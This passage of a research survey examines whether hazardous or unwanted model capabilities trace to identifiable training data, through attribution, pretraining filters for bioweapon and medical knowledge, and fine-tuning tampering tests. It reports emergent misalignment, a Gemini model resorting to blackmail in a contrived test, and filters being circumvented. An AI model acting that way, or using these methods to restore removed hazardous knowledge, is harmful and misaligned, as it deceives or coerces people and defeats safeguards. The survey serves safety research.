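Quirke and colleagues applied attribution to proxy knowledge for biological weapons. They started with one of O'Brien and colleagues' models, which has about seven billion weights and was pretrained on data strictly filtered to remove such knowledge, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens. About 85% of this text came from the documents that accompany WMDP as examples of what a model should forget, and the rest came from the data O'Brien and colleagues had used in the last phase of training. The fine-tuning changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

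Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's loss on the WMDP biology questions that a model cannot answer from the options alone. Scoring tokens instead of documents matters because a single passage can contain both tokens that improve performance and tokens that reduce it. They then removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing a random 10%.

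Removing the influential tokens raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, while removing random ones raised it by 0.003. If this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, removing the influential tokens reduced that probability to about 94% of its previous value on a typical question, and removing random tokens reduced it to about 99.7%.

The knowledge that the model gained from this text was spread unevenly through it. MAGIC found a tenth of the tokens that mattered far more than a typical tenth. The researchers removed those tokens and retrained the model, which gives better evidence than a ranking alone.

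But 10% of the tokens is 13 million, and a 6% drop in probability is small. The loss figures do not show how many more questions the model got wrong, or how much of what it had learned in fine-tuning was lost. The model may well have learned most of the same things from the remaining 90% of the text, as it would if many passages repeated the important points.

The experiment also started from text already selected as relevant, so it shows which parts of a specialist collection matter most. A developer filtering pretraining data has to find the relevant text among hundreds of billions of tokens, where a textbook or news article might cover part of the same material. The developer also could not rely on MAGIC over a whole pretraining run. The starting model already had general biology knowledge, so the experiment could not measure how much that background contributed.

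A developer can use these scores to decide what to remove, but someone else could use them to decide what to emphasise. Quirke and colleagues report that reweighting the tokens they identified as hazardous improves accuracy on the benchmark. They did not release the resulting model, which they say is no more capable than the unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had already published.

### Dispositions

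Choosing influential examples made a clear difference for hazardous knowledge, but almost none for most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied in 2026. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, on 25,000 examples of the kind that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They then studied seven of the resulting model's habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning politically liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

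For each habit, the researchers ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) and a language model that judged each example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Except for refusal, this rarely reduced the habit more than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce its use of bold type either. In one case, the model stopped citing ethical frameworks after they removed the probe's top-ranked examples, but only because the retraining had failed to produce a working assistant.

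To check whether the rankings were simply bad, Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, a test in which they knew which data caused the behaviour. The behaviour was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, removed 6,000 examples chosen by each method, and retrained.

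| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Change in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe worked in the control, where there was a distinct source to find, but EK-FAC did little better than chance. The failure of the judge and the probe on the other habits is therefore more informative than EK-FAC's.

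EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the method based on internal activity but reduced misalignment less, possibly because some bad examples matter more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the advice barely changed this figure. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each removal with 12 random seeds, so the differences are unlikely to come from chance in training.

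Even so, no particular small subset of the advice was necessary, because a random 5% of it, or about 300 examples, produced roughly the full effect. The misalignment was localised in that it all came from one small dataset, but the examples in that dataset were highly redundant. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed between models. Scores computed on one model helped to filter the data for another, but not as well as the second model's own scores.

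Rosser and Lee's preferred explanation for their main result is that fine-tuning mostly elicited habits the model already had. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 has a training stage of 100 billion tokens that includes a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, so it has already seen many examples of how assistants write. Fine-tuning may then just move the model into the role of an assistant, which brings out those habits. Almost any of the 25,000 examples could do that, so removing a few thousand would change little.

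Several of their experiments support this. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits, although bold type and talk of valid feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of OLMo 3 that had not been through the intermediate stage. But the explanation does not cover everything, because the model did seem to have learned in fine-tuning to tell users that their feelings are valid, and filtering still did not remove that habit. Their set-up also only roughly reproduced the real process. It used 1% of the full fine-tuning data, and only 49% of the model's answers passed a test of whether they were usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the official model.

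Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) compared removing examples with replacing them. The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that it is wrong, refusing to believe the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. When they fine-tuned the underlying model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by a more capable Gemini model, it doubted the year and resorted to blackmail. When the answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models, it largely did neither. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the answers, so the researchers investigated only the other two traits further.

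The researchers then picked out the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with another model's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern when they tested the 540 prompts that involved role-play. The new answers presumably taught the model a different habit, whereas after deletion it could still learn the old one from Gemini's other answers. By the removal test, neither behaviour was localised in these prompts, even though the researchers could control both by replacing the answers. Google DeepMind concludes that attribution methods built to predict the effect of removing examples work well for behaviours that depend on a few particular examples, but poorly for those that any large enough set of examples will produce.

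Refusal seems to be closer to the first kind. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked 25% of examples for refusal to their coding-only data, the model began to refuse again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found something similar in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the series. Its developers trained it on 378,000 pairs of answers, each marked to show which was better. Afterwards, it complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if the user added an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut this compliance by 63% without harming the model's mathematics or instruction-following.

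Many of the top-ranked pairs wrongly marked the compliant reply as better than the refusal. Swapping the marks on these pairs cut compliance by 78%, again more than deletion did. Goodfire also traced much of the problem to four of the 20 language models that had written the answers, and leaving out their answers cut it by 84%. Refusal is easier to trace than bold type, probably because it depends on how the training data treats harmful requests, which most examples do not contain. This is inconvenient for safety because developers usually want to keep refusal.

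### Scoring by concept instead of loss

Influence functions usually represent a behaviour by the loss on a specific text. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours training examples that share incidental features with the text. One of their queries was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When they grouped the training examples by theme, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and food.

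Their alternative measures influence on a concept inside the model. A concept here is a direction in the model's internal activity, written v, which researchers might find by comparing the activity during malicious and ordinary answers. Let f_v(z′) be how strongly the activity on query z′ points in that direction. Apart from the choice of sign, the influence function becomes

I_v(z, z′) = ∇f_v(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

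Only the first factor has changed, so the score now estimates how a training example affects the concept instead of the probability of one particular answer. For the revenge query, the top themes became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or mathematical mistakes, depending on the dataset. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how malicious or sycophantic it had become. Scoring by concept worked better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets. The two methods often chose different examples, which is further evidence that a ranking depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour.

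A much simpler score drops the gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds instead of 1,170. The simpler score worked well for medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour they cause. It sometimes failed completely for mathematical mistakes, perhaps because a wrong sum does not look malicious, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model more malicious.

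On a real collection of conversations between people and assistants, the simple score did best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for malicious behaviour from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, so even the full collection did little harm. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that scored as safest gave the same 67 for instructions and 0.8 for malice. More strikingly, the model learned to follow instructions equally well without the other 95% of the data, which fits Rosser and Lee's view that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

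## Filtering documents before training

The most direct way to test whether a capability is localised in data is to filter out the documents that seem responsible and train a model on the rest. Attribution methods only estimate the result of this experiment, and their estimates are not yet reliable over a whole pretraining run. The experiment also accounts for redundancy between documents, because the filter removes all the documents it finds at once.

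Comparing filters is expensive because each one requires another pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000. Researchers therefore try only a few filters and rarely repeat a run to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Filters also make mistakes, which can make the results ambiguous. If the filtered model still has the dangerous knowledge, either that knowledge is diffuse or the filter missed some of the documents that contain it. If the model gets worse at ordinary biology, either dangerous and ordinary biology are hard to separate or the filter removed ordinary biology documents by mistake. Knowing how often a filter makes each kind of mistake helps in interpreting the results.

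### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of the hazardous text that a filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed text that really is hazardous.

recall = hazardous text removed ÷ all hazardous text

precision = hazardous text removed ÷ all text removed

A hypothetical corpus contains 500 billion tokens, of which 0.25%, or 1.25 billion, are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous tokens and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

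| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tokens | 1,187.5 million | 62.5 million |
| Harmless tokens | 9,975 million | 488,775 million |

The filter's recall is 95%, but its precision is only about 11%, because just 1,187.5 million of the 11,162.5 million tokens it discards are hazardous. The corpus has 399 harmless tokens for every hazardous one, so wrongly discarding even 2% of the harmless tokens removes about 10 billion of them. On a test set that was half hazardous, the same filter would have a precision of 98%. A filter's precision on a small set of labelled examples can therefore greatly overstate its precision on the web.

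The 62.5 million hazardous tokens that remain could still matter. The filter's misses are unlikely to be random. A filter built from English journal papers, for example, will tend to miss the same facts in a Spanish forum post. Even if the misses were random, a fact that appeared in 20 documents would remain in one of them on average, and a fact that appeared in 1,000 would remain in 50.

Most filters score each document and remove those above a threshold. A developer can lower the threshold to catch more hazardous text, but the filter will then also discard more harmless text.

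### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 24,453 scientific papers that accompany WMDP as examples of what a model should forget. A language model extracted specialised terms from about 15,000 of these papers and checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

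On a test set of labelled papers and rewritten versions of them, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Its precision was probably much lower on the web. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, to judge about 75,000 web pages that the list had flagged. It labelled only about 11% of them as relevant, although they had told it to count borderline cases as relevant. By that measure, the list was about as imprecise as the invented filter.

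A second stage could recover some of the harmless documents. It used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Most of the expert-labelled examples were journal papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

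This classifier made mistakes too. O'Brien and colleagues published a few randomly chosen documents that it had marked for removal. They included a news report about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The researchers did not measure precision or recall on the training data, but they say false positives were probably common.

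They then trained a series of models with 6.9 billion weights. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included many more scientific papers and examples of questions and instructions, in a final phase called annealing. The models trained on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. Because the models also had the same number of weights and training settings, O'Brien and colleagues argue that they can attribute differences between the models to the data.

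The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text but added the classifier during annealing. An "extra weak" filter used the classifier in both phases and removed a document only if the classifier assigned some part of it a probability above 50% of being relevant. The weak filter's threshold was about 1%.

### What the filtered models knew

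EleutherAI's page for the released baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores for the whole series. The table combines these scores with the share of documents each filter removed. The two WMDP columns give accuracy on the two stricter sets of biology questions. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, answers rated separately | MMLU | Four general tests |
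|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Extra weak | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% | 55.83% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored about 11 percentage points above chance, and the strong filter reduced accuracy to chance. In the multiple-choice format, the two stricter filters removed only 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

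Part of what remained was probably guesswork. The three models used to find guessable questions got between 50% and 55% of the original 1,273 right from the options alone. They would still have scored about 27% to 34% on the 868 questions left after removing the 405 that all three answered correctly. A filtered model that scores 34% or 35% may therefore know very little about the subject, even though its score is well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

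A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed text that looked like exam questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the multiple-choice WMDP questions, so the gap between them did not close.

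Removing so many documents did little harm to other abilities. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. The researchers describe the effects on all the general tests, including school and college biology, as minor. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA is a poor guide to the effect of filtering, because even the unfiltered model's score on it fell from 63% to 47% during annealing.

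These results come from one training run per filter, and chance alone could move a score on 868 questions by a point or two, so little can be concluded from the order of the weak and strong filters. But with every combination of filters the researchers tried, the filtered model did worse than the baseline on both sets of WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised by how little removing so much harmless text hurt the models' performance, and they concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

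Most of the relevant knowledge came from the web text. When the unfiltered model rated each answer separately, it scored 36.06% before annealing and 36.34% at the end of training, according to EleutherAI. Annealing added nearly five points in the multiple-choice format, perhaps because the annealing data contained so many questions and answers. A developer who excluded only specialist collections of scientific papers would therefore have left most of the knowledge in place, although some of the "web text" consisted of scientific papers posted online.

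### Fine-tuning the filtered models

To check whether the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues ran tampering tests and compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity when a chosen topic comes up. On the ordinary tests, circuit breaking looked at least as good as filtering, and the better of its two versions reduced the unfiltered model's WMDP scores to 27.42% and 24.44%.

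The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models with circuit breaking returned to roughly the baseline's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably behind the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperformed the earlier methods by more than a factor of ten.

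Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles about unrelated subjects quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' WMDP scores. Those articles could not have taught a model the biology that WMDP tests, so the models with circuit breaking must already have had that knowledge. The filtered models apparently lacked it, as one would expect if the removed documents had been their main source.

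Still, 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. They describe their models as resistant to tampering but not robust to it, because enough high-quality text would eventually teach a model what the filter had removed.

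Researchers also dispute whether missing knowledge made the filtered models slower to recover. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-tested the same models over a much shorter run and found that the difference in recovery speed could disappear or reverse without changing what the models knew at the start. This weakens the argument that slow recovery is evidence of missing knowledge, but it doesn't affect the low scores before fine-tuning or the results with Wikipedia.

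Filtering gave much less protection in an experiment on medicine. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents most related to medicine from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and trained models with up to about one billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and measured how well they predicted other PubMed text. The largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens. Filtering individual tokens only roughly doubled the number needed.

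The difference from 305 million tokens is very large, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas answering a WMDP question requires a specific fact. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the one O'Brien and colleagues filtered, so more of it probably remained after filtering. The medical experiment also used smaller models. How durable filtering looks may depend a lot on whether a researcher measures text prediction or knowledge of specific facts.

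WMDP scores can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the WMDP papers to be false and added them to the last phase of training, hoping to make the knowledge harder still to recover. This raised the filtered models' scores in several tests. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the questions. The same effect may have contributed to the filtered models' improvement during fine-tuning.

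### Answering from a passage in the prompt

Filtering removed facts but left the ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers. They designed the questions so that an expert could answer from memory, but someone without the background would need the abstract.

The filtered models did little better than chance unless the prompt included the relevant abstract, in which case they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap may remain because the best answers combine information from the abstract with information learned in training.

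The improvement from the abstracts is further evidence that the filtered models lacked the facts. If they had become bad at biology questions, or at multiple-choice questions in general, the abstracts would have helped them less. The improvement also shows that models can learn to find answers in a technical passage without the removed documents. They can presumably learn this skill from almost any explanatory text, so a filter aimed at one subject is unlikely to remove it.

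The test was easier than real use because each prompt contained exactly the right passage and nothing misleading. But language models can now search the web, so gaps in a model's knowledge matter less if the missing information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could then also find and read it without the model.

Circuit breaking prevented the filtered models from using the passages, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. However, none of their models, including those with both defences, withstood being fine-tuned and then given the passages.

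### Anthropic's experiment

Also in August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment with a smaller effect. They compared six ways of recognising information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in order to remove it. These ranged from a list of names that warrant caution to a classifier that worked by prompting the large language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what counted as harmful.

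They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they made some. Claude's answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU served as harmless ones. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The prompted version of Claude had the highest F1, 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task reached 0.94. Running Claude on the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model for the first pass.

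They then trained models on data from three filters: the small model alone, the small model plus the list of names, and a two-step filter that combined the small model with the prompted one. Adding the list did not consistently help, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents containing those names. The two-step filter worked less well than the small model alone, and models trained on its data did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

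This was unexpected, since the prompted classifier had the highest F1 score. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may capture what makes a text harmful better than a prompt does. F1 also depends on the share of hazardous documents in the test set. The hypothetical filter described earlier would get an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that was half hazardous but only 0.19 on its corpus. A good score on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work in pretraining, and the only way to find out is to retrain the model.

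Using the small model alone, the researchers could choose a threshold that reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% reduction relative to chance. At this threshold, they found no significant decline in prose, code, mathematics, or MMLU, including MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics scores were noisy, however, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

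### Why the two effects differ in size

The two experiments' results are closer when the fall in accuracy is measured as a share of the baseline's lead over chance. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, including the guessable ones, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues reduced accuracy from 52.79% to 39.91%. This fall of 12.9 points is more than four times the one Chen and colleagues found at Anthropic, but O'Brien and colleagues' baseline was also much further above chance. Their filter removed 46% of that lead, compared with 33% in the Anthropic experiment.

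O'Brien and colleagues deliberately raised the baseline by including extra scientific text and training until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology questions, so that filtering would have some knowledge to remove. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP, so even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only 8.7 points, to the 25% expected from guessing.

The remaining difference could have several causes. The keyword list came from the papers used to write WMDP's biology questions, so it matched the test unusually well. Anthropic's classifier had a broader target and no such advantage. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, whereas Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that left useful abilities intact and did not publish how much data it removed. Nobody can therefore compare the two filters at the same level of strictness.

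Model size may also matter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that, in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering reduced performance on the forget domain more in larger models. Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as medium-sized. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

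### How much of the data matters

The strong filter removed 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million of 410 million), but the knowledge that WMDP tests almost certainly came from a much smaller share. Llama classified only about 11% of the flagged web pages in its sample as relevant, and 11% of 8.42% is a little under 1% of the corpus.

The extra weak filter removed almost exactly that share, 0.94% of the web documents, along with 2.02% of the annealing documents. Averaged over the two stricter WMDP sets, accuracy fell by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter. So the documents most clearly about the subject, roughly one in a hundred, accounted for about 60% of the effect. (It is no coincidence that the two estimates of the relevant share agree, because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels.)

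The other 40%, which came from documents that the strong filter removed and the extra weak filter kept, is harder to interpret. The classifier may have scored some of these documents too low even though they contained the relevant facts. If so, a better filter could get the full effect while removing far less text. Others may have been ordinary virology or medicine that helps a model work out the answers, which would mean there is no clean boundary between the hazardous subject and related subjects. The 40% figure is also rough, since it depends on one training run for each filter.

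Even 1% of the corpus is about four million documents, and the knowledge may be spread quite thinly among them. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 documents from the annealing data that the classifier scored as most relevant. This raised WMDP scores less than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers did, especially when the models had to rate answers separately. The researchers expect the gap would narrow if they used everything the filter had removed. This suggests that the models had learned the knowledge from a very large number of documents on the same subject, each contributing a little. The knowledge is localised in that a filter can find those documents by topic and remove them, but removing only a short list of them would not be enough.

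## Filtering single tokens, and the effect of model size

The filters described so far keep or discard whole documents. They remove harmless text from the training data when they discard documents that are only partly about the unwanted subject, and they leave relevant text in documents about other subjects. GPT-2 learned its basic French from leftover text of this kind. Grosse and colleagues had also found that influence can vary a lot between the tokens of a single passage. Rathi and Radford therefore tried filtering tokens instead of documents.

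Most documents in their corpus mixed medical and non-medical text. According to their classifier, only about 23% contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. For comparison, they built a document filter, which discarded 18% of documents. About half of the text it discarded was non-medical and therefore harmless, and at least 59% of all documents stayed in the corpus with one or more medical tokens.

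### Finding the medical tokens

Rathi and Radford defined medicine, their forget domain, by the topics of the exams they planned to use as tests. It included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or non-medical genetics. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even their largest models had done poorly on the medical tests in early trials on ordinary web text. That would have left little medical capability for filtering to remove.

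Labelled documents are easy to come by, but labelled tokens are not. The researchers made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, of which few are active at once:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
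2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). One feature was not enough, because a general health feature also responds to words from biochemistry.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed. This way the label covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

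Running a nine-billion-weight model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled only a sample and trained a less compute-intensive classifier on 8.2 million tokens from it. Whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term depends on the words on both sides of it, so they trained two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined internal activations. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for the same kind of classifier on top of ModernBERT-Large, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' second-stage filter.

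The flagged tokens were then handled in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them. Removal is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in sentences that the model still has to learn other things from.

### What the filtered models lost

Token filtering gave a better trade-off than document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights on data filtered with varying strictness, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token and document filters did the same damage to a model's predictions of medical papers, the token filters did less damage to its predictions of biology papers. Token filters had higher precision at the same recall.

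The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, were capable enough to be tested on exam questions. After either kind of filtering, they scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores on the licensing exam and the medical parts of MMLU more than document filtering did. It also slightly reduced performance in biology. The researchers saw no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

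They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of at least 10 (the paper gives both 10 and 20), and document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold involves "a lack of heat, usually below 10°C". It had apparently kept only the everyday meaning of "cold".

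Medical knowledge was therefore localised in this corpus in the sense that a classifier could find and remove the text responsible with little damage to the rest. It did not meet the full definition, though, because that text was not a small part of the corpus.

### How compute slowdown works

Rathi and Radford summarise the effect of filtering by the compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's loss on medical papers against its training compute, on logarithmic axes. Then they found the point on the unfiltered line that matched a filtered model's loss.

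compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

For the models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical papers no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

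The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. It would be easy to conclude that larger filtered models know less medicine, but their predictions of medical text improved with size too, only more slowly than those of the unfiltered models. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a filtered model always does as well as an unfiltered model trained with the square root of its compute:

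| Compute used by the filtered model | Compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The slowdown and the middle column, which measures how good the filtered model is, both rise tenfold from each row to the next.

More generally, suppose that with compute C the unfiltered models' loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the filtered models' loss in proportion to C^(−β). Setting the two losses equal gives

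matching unfiltered compute ∝ C^(β/α)

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β is positive but smaller than α, as Rathi and Radford found, both quantities grow. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. They note in a blog post with the same title that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

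The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it looks, because it was probably extrapolated beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. Their largest model therefore used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, which had 61 million weights. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series.

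The slowdown of 7,000 also depends on what the loss measures. A model that is never trained to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it understands medicine. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, corrected for this in their own experiments by letting each model readjust how often it expected each token before they measured the loss. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that text prediction gives loss masking an unfair advantage, so they also used exams and written answers. Those tests confirm that the models lost real knowledge, but nobody can convert the results into a slowdown of 7,000.

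### Fine-tuning on medical papers

Rathi and Radford also tested tampering by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they included a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion weights, matching the unfiltered model took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

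Before fine-tuning, RMU looked like the strongest of these methods, with a loss on medical text three times that of token removal. Most of that advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, so a very high loss is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Shilov and colleagues got a similar result after removing biology from Wikipedia and training models with 254 million weights. The RMU model caught up with the unfiltered one after 13 million tokens of biology, while the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

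These comparisons show only that filtering lasts longer than one unlearning method, RMU. Filtering did not last long in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, even when they filtered by token. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover the capability after either method, though RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did.

### Recognising a subject the model never learned

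Developers usually want a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a model trained without any text on a subject might fail to recognise questions about it. Earlier work gives this worry some support, because models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical content. A simple classifier using their internal activity separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's, and the gap closed as models grew. The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it refused hardly any ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

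They suggest that the models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would explain the contrast with toxicity, since toxic text mostly consists of words that a model has also seen in harmless contexts. It also fits another test on their smallest models, where token filtering made it harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all questions about a removed subject, but probably not to answer questions about one part of it and refuse those about another.

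### Mistakes in the labels

To test how much label quality matters, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the decisions made by their best classifier, which disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. The first few extra errors weakened the filtering most, and the slowdown levelled off once the labels were poor.

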